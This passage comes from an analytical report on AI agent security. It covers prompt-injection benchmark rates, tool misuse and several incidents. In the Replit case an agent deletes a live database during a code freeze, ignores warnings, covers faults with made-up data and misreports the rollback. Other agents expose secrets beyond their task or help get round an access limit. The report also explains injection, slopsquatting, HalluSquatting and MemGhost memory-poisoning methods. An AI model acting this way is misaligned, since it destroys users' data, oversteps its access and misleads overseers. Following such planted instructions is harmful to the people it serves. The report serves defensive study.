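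Successful attacks were even more concentrated in computer use. Shade had about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 with thinking, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The success rate in the one affected scenario was about 7.5%, nearly 14 times the published average. Successes on the IPI benchmark were also concentrated, but less so. If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

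The average over scenarios can be badly misleading for a company that deploys one agent to do one job. If the shop's assistant resembles the weak scenario, an attacker has a 7.5% chance of hijacking it per attempt and a 54% chance within ten attempts. If it resembles one of the other 13, the chance may be close to zero, though by the rule of three, 200 failed attempts cannot rule out a rate of 1%. The published totals do not identify the weak scenario, so the shop's developer has to attack the assistant with its actual tools and instructions to find out which case applies.

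For a software supplier with thousands of customers, the average may predict the total number of hijackings fairly well if the customers' tasks resemble those in the test. But most of the hijackings would affect the few customers whose tasks are easy to attack, so their risk would be much higher than the overall rate.

### Tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI also measured how often indirect injections work on the three GPT-5.6 models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results. The models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's results from their order in Anthropic's table.

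| Model | OpenAI's tests, success per attempt | Anthropic's table, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had also used to train GPT-5.6, while the IPI attacks came from people in Gray Swan's competition. Training a model to resist one attacker's methods may not make it equally resistant to another's.

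The method of counting could also reverse a ranking, even if the attacks were the same. Suppose attacks on one model succeed 40% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the others. The average success rate is 4% per attempt, and an attacker who makes 15 attempts at each scenario will almost certainly succeed in 10% of the scenarios. Suppose attacks on a second model succeed 3% of the time in every scenario. The average is lower, but the same attacker would succeed in about 37% of the scenarios. No published result shows whether this happened with Sol and Luna.

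Anthropic's table is probably the better guide for a developer choosing between the models. Less than one percentage point separates them in OpenAI's tests, while Luna is more than twice as easy to attack as Sol in Anthropic's. The attacks in Anthropic's tests also come from outside both companies.

Rankings also change between tests within Anthropic's document. In a test of browser agents, the company used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. With thinking but without added protections, 29.7% of attempts succeeded on Mythos 5, 3.7% on Opus 5 and 0.9% on Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 in the browser, although it did better in computer use and on the IPI benchmark. Opus 5 had the lowest rates in those two tests, but Sonnet 5 had lower rates than Opus 5 in programming and in the browser.

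Thinking had no consistent effect either. With thinking, Opus 4.8 was more resistant in programming but less resistant in the browser, where the attack success rate rose from 17.8% to 31.5%. A shop owner who reads that one model is "the most robust" therefore needs to know which kind of agent the developer tested and with which settings.

### Attack rates since late 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it was among the models most resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on it still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%. Successes were concentrated here too, since if every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in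 100 attempts.

These results come from Anthropic's tests with Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 4.5's rate was 4.7% in these tests, 0.5% in the public competition and 2.5% in the later run of selected attacks. The three figures differ because the attacks differed, so comparing the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 with the 0.2% for Opus 5 does not measure progress. Anthropic has since retired the older benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason.

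Comparisons within one test are safer, and they point to rapid improvement in 2026. Between Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July, the success rate of attacks on browser agents with thinking fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. In programming and computer use, it fell by a factor of about 13. TechRepublic describes an attack that plants fake reasoning steps in the text a model reads, which worked more than 95% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fake reasoning was also the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the competition, although it worked in only 4.3% of attempts that used it.

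The newest figures are from September 2026. OpenAI reports that attacks in its own indirect tests succeeded 0.21% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% for the previous generation. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Astra ran with safeguards on, so the model's own resistance may not account for all of this drop. The 8.5% also can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because Astra faced a larger and partly newer set of attacks. OpenAI reports substantial improvements for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark.

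The trend is clearest for these two companies because they publish the most. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent and OpenAI for one. OpenAI's result was a single score against known attacks. Google reported none in its documents for the Gemini 3 models. A company may test thoroughly without publishing the results, but then its customers can't compare them with other companies' results.

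Falling success rates for fixed attacks can also overstate progress, because attackers who revise their attempts generally do better, as CAISI and others have found. Jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, show a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks on GPT-5.2 by the testing company Promptfoo succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns.

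The 0.2% for Opus 5 comes from a fixed set of attacks that people had written against other models. For earlier models, Anthropic had also reported results from a program that paid outsiders to attack the latest model directly. That program was not yet running for Opus 5 when the model came out.

### Why these rates are not the chance of a breach

The success rates are shares of attacks, so they do not measure how many attacks a company will face. At 400 emails a day, the shop's assistant reads 146,000 a year. If one in 10,000 contained a serious attack, there would be about 15 attacks a year. If each had a 0.2% chance of success, the shop would have about a 3% chance of at least one successful attack that year. At the 7.5% rate from the weak computer-use scenario, that chance would be about 69%. If an attack came only once in ten years, the yearly chance would be below 1% even at the higher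 rate. The small number of known attacks in the wild does not show which of these assumptions is closest to reality.

Real attackers face some disadvantages that testers do not. Anthropic notes that attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A stranger who writes to the shop does not know its tools or instructions, whereas participants in the competition could read the conversation and knew the exact tool call they needed. Companies may also add protections that these tests left out.

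Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can hijack any agent that reads it, so one attacker can reach many agents at once. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.2% followed its instructions, the attacker would control 200 of them. Because successful attacks are concentrated in certain tasks, the actual number could be close to zero or far higher, depending on what the agents were doing when they read the page.

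The rates also count every success equally, however much harm it does. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in one of the company's offices. GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, cancel someone else's order, and offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents. Each of these would count as one success. Hijacking the shop's assistant would also count as one, but the shop's loss would depend on whether the assistant could refund only $20 or any amount.

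## Tool misuse: harmful actions through permitted tools

The shop's assistant uses the same refund tool whether it is helping a customer, following a thief's instructions or confusing two orders. An attack success rate counts only the refunds made on a thief's instructions. Tracing one tool call from the model's output to the payment company's reply makes the other failures easier to understand.

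### The parts of a tool call

Suppose a customer writes that three mugs arrived broken. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments. It also controls the timing, because the software normally carries out a call as soon as the model requests it. The software adds the credentials, such as a password or digital key, that the payment company uses to identify who is making the request. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

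| Part of the call | Correct refund | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The refund tool | The model cancels the whole order, including a teapot that arrived intact |
| Arguments | Order 4172, $54 | Order 4127, or $540 |
| Timing | After the order lookup | Before the lookup, or before the customer has returned an item she must send back |
| Credentials | A key for refunds to retail customers | A key that also covers the shop's wholesale customers |
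| Reading of the result | After a timeout, the model checks whether the refund went through | The model assumes the refund failed and issues a second one |

The model's output determines which tool is called, with what arguments and when, so all three can vary from run to run. The credentials stay the same until someone at the shop changes them, and they limit how much damage a mistake in any of the three can do.

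A model can cause harm by misreading the result of a tool call that ran without error. If an order lookup returns an empty list, the customer may have no orders, or the search may have used a misspelled name or the wrong database. A model that assumes the wrong explanation will base its next action on a false belief.

### Why the payment company accepts a wrong refund

When the refund request arrives, the payment company's software can check that the key is valid, that the order exists, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. A refund to the wrong Ms. Baker passes all these checks. The software cannot check whether the refund is right, because that depends on the reason for it, and the request does not include the email, the shop's refund policy or the other orders the model considered.

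An attacker can turn the assistant into a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. Suppose a company's printing program is allowed to open every file because it prints for all departments. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the program to print it. The computer checks only the printing program's permissions, so it opens the file, and the clerk gets the payroll without stealing a password.

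In the shop, a customer has no credential for the refund tool but can write an email that leads the assistant to use its own. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, points out that an agent can use its permissions for anyone who influences its instructions, even if that person never has the credential.

The company can fix the printing program by having it check whether the clerk may read the file, because the program can identify who made the request. With an agent, the source of a request is often unclear. The assistant's context may contain the refund policy, an email from one customer, a gift message from another and the model's own earlier text. Any of these may have influenced the refund call, and the call contains no record of which one did.

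Several valid requests can also be combined to steal data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025) describes attacks that the security researcher Ari Marzouk found in code editors with built-in agents. In one, planted text leads the agent to read a file of secrets and then write a settings file. The settings file links to a description of its format at a web address the attacker controls. The editor automatically requests that address, and the request carries the secrets to the attacker.

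Programming agents routinely read and write files, and editors have long been able to fetch format descriptions. Marzouk says developers of AI editors treated such features as safe because they had existed for years. He found attacks that worked on every AI editor he tested. His demonstrations show what attackers could do with permitted tools, but not how often anyone has done it.

### A mistaken choice: the Replit database

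In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tested Replit, a service whose agent builds software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

In Lemkin's account on SaaStr, the agent received empty results from the database and responded with destructive commands, despite the freeze. It also kept changing code after eleven warnings in capital letters. Its credentials gave it direct access to live data while it was working on a development version. Lemkin accepts some of the blame for this because he had not realized that the preview and development versions shared a database.

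A model may choose a destructive command because other software recommends it. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, admits that older versions of its software suggested erasing the database and starting over whenever it got into a state the software could not manage. The command was meant for developers with disposable test data, but people and later their agents used it on data they needed. Other commands change a database to match the description in the program's code and delete any data that no longer fits. An agent can therefore choose a destructive command without an attacker's involvement, although this does not establish what happened at Replit.

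The best evidence for the deletion is a public statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who had reason to deny it. He wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible". Lemkin, who posted screenshots of his conversation with the agent, is the source for the extent of the loss and the number of warnings.

The cause of the deletion is much less certain. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" at the empty results. But a model asked about its own behavior generates a plausible answer from the text in its context, and that answer is not a record of the cause. TechTarget quotes Lemkin complaining, the day before he reported the deletion, that the agent had been covering up faults with made-up data and reports.

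The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function had worked, although Fortune describes him as recovering the data manually. The Stack notes that Replit's instructions already described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

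Neither man blamed an attacker. It is less clear whether the deletion was a rare outcome or what this agent would usually have done in the same situation. To find out, Replit would have to run the agent many times from the same context and count the deletions.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the weakness could have been exposed before release by testing how severe the agent's errors were and whether a ban on deleting the database held when the instructions changed. Such tests would probably catch a common failure, but they could have missed a rare deletion, and the study did not test Replit's agent. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's browser agent Operator made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

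After the incident, Masad announced better rollback functions and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit also separated the databases automatically, and its documentation now says that the agent's sessions use the development database while the published program uses another. This separation would protect the live data even if the model made the same choice again, so the deletion was also a case of excessive access.

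### A hostile instruction: Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an add-on programming assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* revealed that a hacker had put a hostile instruction into the assistant and Amazon had published it in an official release. The instruction told the model to return the user's computer to a "near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. The attacker did not need to write a program to delete files because programming assistants already have tools that can do so. The security company Cycode uses the case as its example of tool misuse in a guide to OWASP's agentic list.

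AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, says the text got in because the system that built the product held a digital key with too many permissions. The hacker used this key to add code to the product's public repository, and the next release included the code automatically. According to the hacker, SC Media reports, proposing a change on July 13 was enough to obtain administrator credentials. The release followed on July 17. People had installed the assistant more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that is not a count of the computers that received the compromised version.

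According to AWS, the code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error. AWS withdrew the version and published a clean one. The hacker claims to have made the instruction ineffective on purpose, which is compatible with AWS's account if the syntax error was deliberate.

The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that Amazon could not know that no customer had lost data. The instruction would have recorded its deletions only in a file on the affected computer, where Amazon could not see it. The objection is good if Amazon was relying on an absence of complaints, but a syntax error is better evidence because it would stop the code on every computer. AWS also published a digital fingerprint of the faulty version, so anyone with a copy can confirm it is that version and look for the error.

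Amazon confirms that it distributed the hostile code, but the main evidence that the code did no damage is Amazon's own inspection. The incident also doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed the instruction, since the instruction apparently never reached it. Because the instruction was shipped as part of the product, a model that had learned to distrust emails and web pages might still have trusted it.

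Amazon Q was also vulnerable to the more common kind of injection, through files. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that some commands for searching files and displaying text could run without the user's confirmation after the assistant had accessed a malicious file. One of them, "find", can also run another program on every file it finds, so an agent allowed to use it without confirmation can run other programs without confirmation too.

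The 2026 cases in which agents exceeded their authorized scope during testing have a different cause, because they required no hostile input. In one of these cases, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Access wider than the task needs

An agent can cause a security problem while doing exactly what its user asked. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed with its monitoring product. A quality-assurance engineer asked a programming assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access key, and the project's instructions told it which file to look in. That file also contained production passwords, a key to the personnel system and credentials for a business-analysis service.

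The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks. Once, it was working in a new copy of the project without the file, so it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share. This exposed more passwords. The assistant then recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

Reading a file changes nothing, but it can expose secrets. The result of each tool call goes into the model's context, and if the model runs on a provider's server, the context goes there too. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) notes that the provider may then log the secrets or keep temporary copies. The article describes a GitGuardian product that can block a risky tool call before it runs. If the product finds a secret in the result of a call, it can only warn the user, because the call has already run.

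No attacker was involved. The assistant found the key it was looking for, but the other secrets were in the same file. OWASP treats identity and privilege abuse as a separate threat from tool misuse. The evidence for this case is thin because it comes from NordLayer, which sells protection against such problems, and TechRadar does not name the company affected. The exposure of a password also does not prove that anyone stole it.

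In NordLayer's other case, an employee wanted an assistant to read internal pages that its official connection could not open. The employee asked whether a new access key would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The restriction failed because it applied only to the official connection, and the employee's own rights were broad enough to open another route. The employee proposed the workaround, so the model was not solely to blame.

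There is more evidence of agents leaving secrets in their own settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in the command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. They contained 2,539 secrets, including an administrator's cloud key and the owner's password for a database of medical records.

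To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that the user's computer should not upload. But the list stays on that computer, so the file is unprotected when someone copies the project to another machine. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets, Claude co-authored the change that exposed them. Standard scanners often miss these secrets because they look for long random strings, while a password in a command can be an ordinary word. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

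Apiiro also sells security products, but others can check its findings because the files were public. Most of the files contained no secrets. Help Net Security cites GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, about 11,000 times as many as Apiiro found. Agents' settings files are therefore probably a small part of a much older problem. These exposures also differ from the quality-assurance engineer's case because the agent often needed the password for the command, but the password stayed in a file long after the command finished.

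### Wrong charges and refunds in simulated customer service

Incidents like these do not show how often agents misuse their tools, because nobody counts the calls that go well, but researchers can examine every call in a simulation. In the simulated airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common violation was incorrect charges and refunds, including refunds above what the customer paid and credits of the wrong value. The researchers attribute these errors to the difficulty of precise calculation, which can lead an agent to enter a wrong amount even when it chooses the right tool at the right time.

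The other violations included accessing an account without properly verifying the customer's identity, canceling or changing a booking without the customer's agreement, and making an unauthorized exception for someone who pleaded or threatened to complain. Severe violations occurred, but rarely.

The researchers measure the risk from violations as

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

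Risk is the share of tasks with at least one violation, multiplied by the average severity in those tasks, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An assistant that breaks a rule in 5% of emails, always with low severity, has a risk of 0.0125. So does one that breaks a rule in only 1.25% of emails, always with high severity. At 400 emails a day, the shop would get about 20 small errors from the first assistant and 5 severe ones from the second. The combined reliability score therefore leaves out safety, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare but severe violations.

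The weights also reflect judgments that a shop might not share. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, under instructions to score exposed personal data between 6 and 8 and destructive operations at least 8.5. The researchers counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A leaked address would therefore normally count half as much as a deleted database, even if the leak put someone in danger.

The simulation included no deliberate attacks, so it is good evidence that agents issue wrong refunds without an attacker. But a shop with different tools and policies cannot use the results to estimate its own error rate.

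### One refund with three possible explanations

Suppose the shop's owner finds a log entry showing that the assistant refunded $54 for order 4127 and that the payment company approved it. The entry closes with a note that three mugs had arrived broken. The owner knows the refund was wrong, but the entry fits three explanations.

The assistant may have mistaken one customer for another. Ms. Baker forgot her order number, so the model searched by surname and found two customers called Baker, each with an order for three mugs. It chose order 4127, which belonged to the other Ms. Baker.

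The refund may also have been a theft. In that case, a man bought three mugs as order 4127, received them in perfect condition, and used a hidden paragraph in an email to tell the assistant to refund him.

Or the assistant may have had too much access. Order 4127 came from a café that buys at wholesale prices. Its mugs really had arrived broken, and the assistant correctly applied the only refund policy it had. But the owner always settles wholesale claims with a credit on the next invoice, so the café was compensated twice. The assistant was supposed to handle only retail orders, but its key also worked for wholesale orders.

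The tool, amount, credentials and approval are the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the owner needs the full context from just before the refund call, including the text of the email as the model received it. Opening the original email would not reveal white text on a white background. The owner also needs the results of the order lookups and a record of the model version and settings.

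With this record, the developer can replay the case using a simulated refund tool and change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change in the replay | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken choice | Nothing, but run it many times | The wrong refund recurs in some or all runs, and no text in the context asks for it |
| Hostile instruction | Remove the suspicious paragraph | The wrong refund disappears or becomes much rarer |
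| Excessive access | Limit the key to retail orders | The model still requests the refund, but the refund tool rejects it |

The developer has to run each version several times because the output varies. Suppose the assistant issues the wrong refund in 18 of 20 runs with the hidden paragraph and in none of 20 without it. By the rule of three, the true rate without the paragraph could be as high as about 15%, but that is far below the 90% observed with it, so the paragraph clearly made a difference.

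More than one explanation can be correct. If the assistant had needed an employee's approval to refund more than $20, the hidden paragraph alone could not have caused the $54 refund. Similarly, the Replit deletion involved both a bad choice and access to live data, and the hacker who planted the hostile instruction in Amazon Q needed a key with too many permissions.

If the owner asks the assistant why it issued the refund, he has to check the answer against the log, because the answer may be wrong. The assistant in NordLayer's case correctly reported that it had exposed secrets, but Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information about the rollback. If the assistant and the employees share one account with the payment company, that company's records will not show whether the assistant or an employee issued the refund.

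When the full context is missing, other refunds may help identify the cause. Theft is more likely if several refunds went to the same customer or followed emails with similar wording. Wrong refunds scattered among customers with common surnames suggest a fault in how the assistant chooses orders. If all the wrong refunds were for wholesale orders, the owner should check the key's permissions first.

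## Errors passed on to other software, memory and agents

A wrong refund costs the shop money as soon as the payment company approves it. Other faulty outputs do no harm until a person or program uses them, for example when a browser displays the model's text, a programmer installs a package the model named, or an agent reads a false note it saved a week earlier.

### Model text in browsers and databases

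Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes the words a visitor reads with commands for the browser. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts commands into a page on someone else's website. The visitor's browser runs them as if they came from the site, so the attacker can steal the cookie that keeps the visitor signed in. Web developers have long prevented this by making the browser treat anything a visitor types as plain text. *Trusting AI Output?*, an article by Auth0, which sells sign-in software, warns that developers often fail to take the same precaution with text from a model.

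Auth0's main example is a chatbot that summarizes web pages. A user asks for a summary of a page that an attacker controls. The page contains a request to include a "helpful debugging script", and the model copies the script into its summary. The application then inserts the summary into its own page as HTML, so the user's browser runs the script, which sends the user's cookie to the attacker's server.

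Auth0's example has a technical flaw, because browsers do not run a script element inserted with innerHTML. They do run commands attached to some other elements, such as an image that fails to load, so an attacker could use one of those instead. Auth0's solution, which is to use textContent in place of innerHTML, works in both cases because the browser displays the commands as text and does not run them.

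Databases and command lines have the same weakness. Auth0 describes a sales tool in which a model turns questions into SQL. A malicious user asks for a list of toys and adds a request to delete the users table. If the program runs whatever the model writes, the database carries out both commands. The program can avoid this by using a fixed, parameterized query and letting the model supply only the product category.

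Browsers and databases, unlike language models, can reliably separate instructions from data, so a developer can stop them from running a model's output as commands even after an attacker has hijacked the model.

Auth0's cases are hypothetical. The nearest demonstration on a real product is EchoLeak, in which an application loaded an image from an address that the hijacked model had written. Faulty output can also cause problems without an attacker, as when a customer-service model invented form codes and its buttons silently failed to appear. Vinay notes that such output can be well formed and still break a business rule, so the next program accepts it without an error. If the shop's assistant writes "54" for a $54 refund and the payment software expects cents, the customer receives 54 cents.

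### Package names that models invent

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. A programmer installs a package with a one-line command containing its name, and the package can then run code on their computer.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. For example, a model combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to the Root.cz article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

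*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these names. In it, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. About half the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of widely used packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

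The researchers also tested whether invented names would recur. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that they took 500 requests that had produced an invented package, ran each one ten more times, and found that 43% of the invented names appeared every time. According to Root.cz, 39% appeared only once. An attacker can therefore send a model common programming requests and focus on the invented names that recur. The 43% applies only to requests that had already produced an invented name, so it is not the chance that an ordinary request will produce one.

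Removing random sampling does not stop models from inventing package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named with ordinary settings did not exist. The share was still 19.3% when the software always picked the most likely token, because for some requests the invented name is the model's most likely answer.

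The leading models invent fewer package names, but they have barely improved on the best models of 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the requests from the 2024 study to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the earlier study. The study that found a much higher rate, 24.7%, included some very small models, which probably explains the difference.

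These rates also depend on how researchers check the names. Churilov's earlier versions gave higher figures, partly because a Python program may refer to a package by a name different from its registry name, and he had counted some of these correct references as invented. After he excluded them and checked the remaining names against the live registries, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. He is an independent researcher and the work is a preprint, but he published each correction and its cause.

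All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies at once. But the registries block some of these names, and four are in a part of npm reserved for an existing organization.

Slopsquatting does not need prompt injection. The model invents a package name by itself, the programmer runs the suggested command, and the registry supplies the package that the attacker has registered under that name. A filter that searches incoming text for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the attacker writes nothing that the model reads. Checking that the package exists doesn't help either once the attacker has registered it. A fully repeatable model would make the attacker's work easier, since every invented name would recur whenever someone sent the same request.

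### Evidence that attackers use invented names

In an early experiment, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso Security published an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly invented. Root.cz reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated programs also download packages, so this figure doesn't show how many programmers downloaded it. Alibaba copied the installation command into the documentation of one of its projects.

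A package name invented by a model can also spread without an attacker. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that 237 GitHub repositories referred to one such package, react-codeshift, about three months after a model generated the name. The name spread through skill files, which are written instructions for agents. People copied and translated these files without checking the package, and some of the files included instructions to install it. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced the spread.

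The best evidence of a real attack is PhantomRaven, a campaign on npm that Koi Security revealed in October 2025. Koi linked some of the package names to slopsquatting. SC Media's *PhantomRaven malware distributed via npm package registry* reports that CrowdStrike also found both slopsquatted names and slight misspellings of real names. The packages stole programmers' login credentials. CrowdStrike says the person responsible, who claims to hunt for security flaws in return for rewards, targeted at least nine organizations. The names do not prove that a model recommended a package to any particular victim.

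In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links the campaign to package names that models invent. The evidence here is weaker, because attackers were choosing plausible names like these long before language models recommended packages.

Churilov measured how often anyone registers invented package names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 were in a registry about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. His list of names that all five models invented had accidentally been public for most of that time, yet those names were no more likely to be registered than the others. This suggests that few attackers were systematically collecting invented names, although attackers could have been collecting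 different names by using different requests. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had hosted malware before removing it.

### Invented addresses that lead to hostile text

An attacker can combine a model's invented names with prompt injection. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called HalluSquatting. When a programmer asks an agent to download the project "librepods" from GitHub, the agent needs the owner's account name, and the model often guesses it. In the study, models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending projects. An attacker can find the most common wrong guess, register that account, and put a project there with instructions for agents. An agent that makes the same guess downloads the wrong project, reads the instructions, and may run the attacker's program.

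The programming assistant Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, downloaded the attacker's project in 7 of 20 attempts and ran the planted code in 5 of those 7. Another assistant, Windsurf, downloaded it in all 20 attempts and ran the code in 13. The researchers also registered invented names for skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The personal assistant OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, installed the false skill and ran its code in all 10 attempts.

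The attacker does not need to contact the victim, as an email attacker would, because the model's error leads the agent to the hostile text. The attack worked on real products in the study. However, the researchers chose projects and skills whose names models tended to get wrong, and made only 10 or 20 attempts with each product, so the rates do not apply to ordinary downloads. The researchers think an attacker could use this method to build the "botnet" in the title, a network of hijacked computers.

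### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The shop's assistant might record that a customer wants replacements instead of refunds. Even if it writes this note on another customer's record in only one run out of a hundred, every later session that loads the note starts from false information, and that other customer may be refused refunds repeatedly.

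An attacker can also plant a false note in an agent's memory, which security researchers call memory poisoning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated one such attack, MemGhost, in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026). The attacker sends one email to a person whose agent reads the inbox, and the email gets the agent to save a false note without mentioning it in its reply. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with a false note that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. A user who asked about the limit weeks later could get a wrong answer, even after deleting the email.

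The attacker cannot see whether the email worked, so the researchers did the trial and error on a copy of such an agent on their own computers. They trained a language model to write emails for this copy to read. An email earned a higher score if the agent saved the false note and if its reply revealed nothing. After training, the model could write an email for a new false note in one attempt, without access to the victim's agent.

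The researchers prepared 108 cases, used 52 for training and tested the attack on the other 56. They counted an attack as a full success only if the agent saved the note, its reply did not reveal the attack, and the note affected its behavior in a later session. The agent checked the inbox on a schedule in background tests and at the user's request in foreground tests.

| Model | Note saved, background | Full success, background | Full success, foreground |
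|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false note in 98.2% of foreground cases, but its foreground figure is low because its long replies often mentioned what it had done. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to work quietly and reply briefly makes an attack harder to notice. Simpler attacks were much less reliable. A plain request to save the note silently never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, although it fully succeeded in 78.6% of background cases on Grok 4.1 Fast.

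MemGhost is a laboratory demonstration. The Hacker News notes that the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not show whether a spam filter would have blocked it. The tests also did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which resist other injections much better than their predecessors. Still, the agents ran real email software, and the attack also worked on two other agent programs and on a different kind of memory.

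Web pages can also put false information into an assistant's memory. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint with a travel assistant. The assistant's browser tool extracted all the text from a page, including text hidden from people, and the assistant saved a fake travel company as a trusted one. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended that company.

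The delay makes such attacks hard to detect. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher at the University of Calgary describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some changed the agent's behavior gradually, and others had no effect until a particular request arrived. Checks of single steps could miss both kinds until the harm appeared. If the shop's owner investigated a wrong refund, the email that caused it might be weeks old, so he would need a record of when the assistant wrote each note and what it was reading at the time.

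### Small errors over many steps

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all $n$ steps correctly is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

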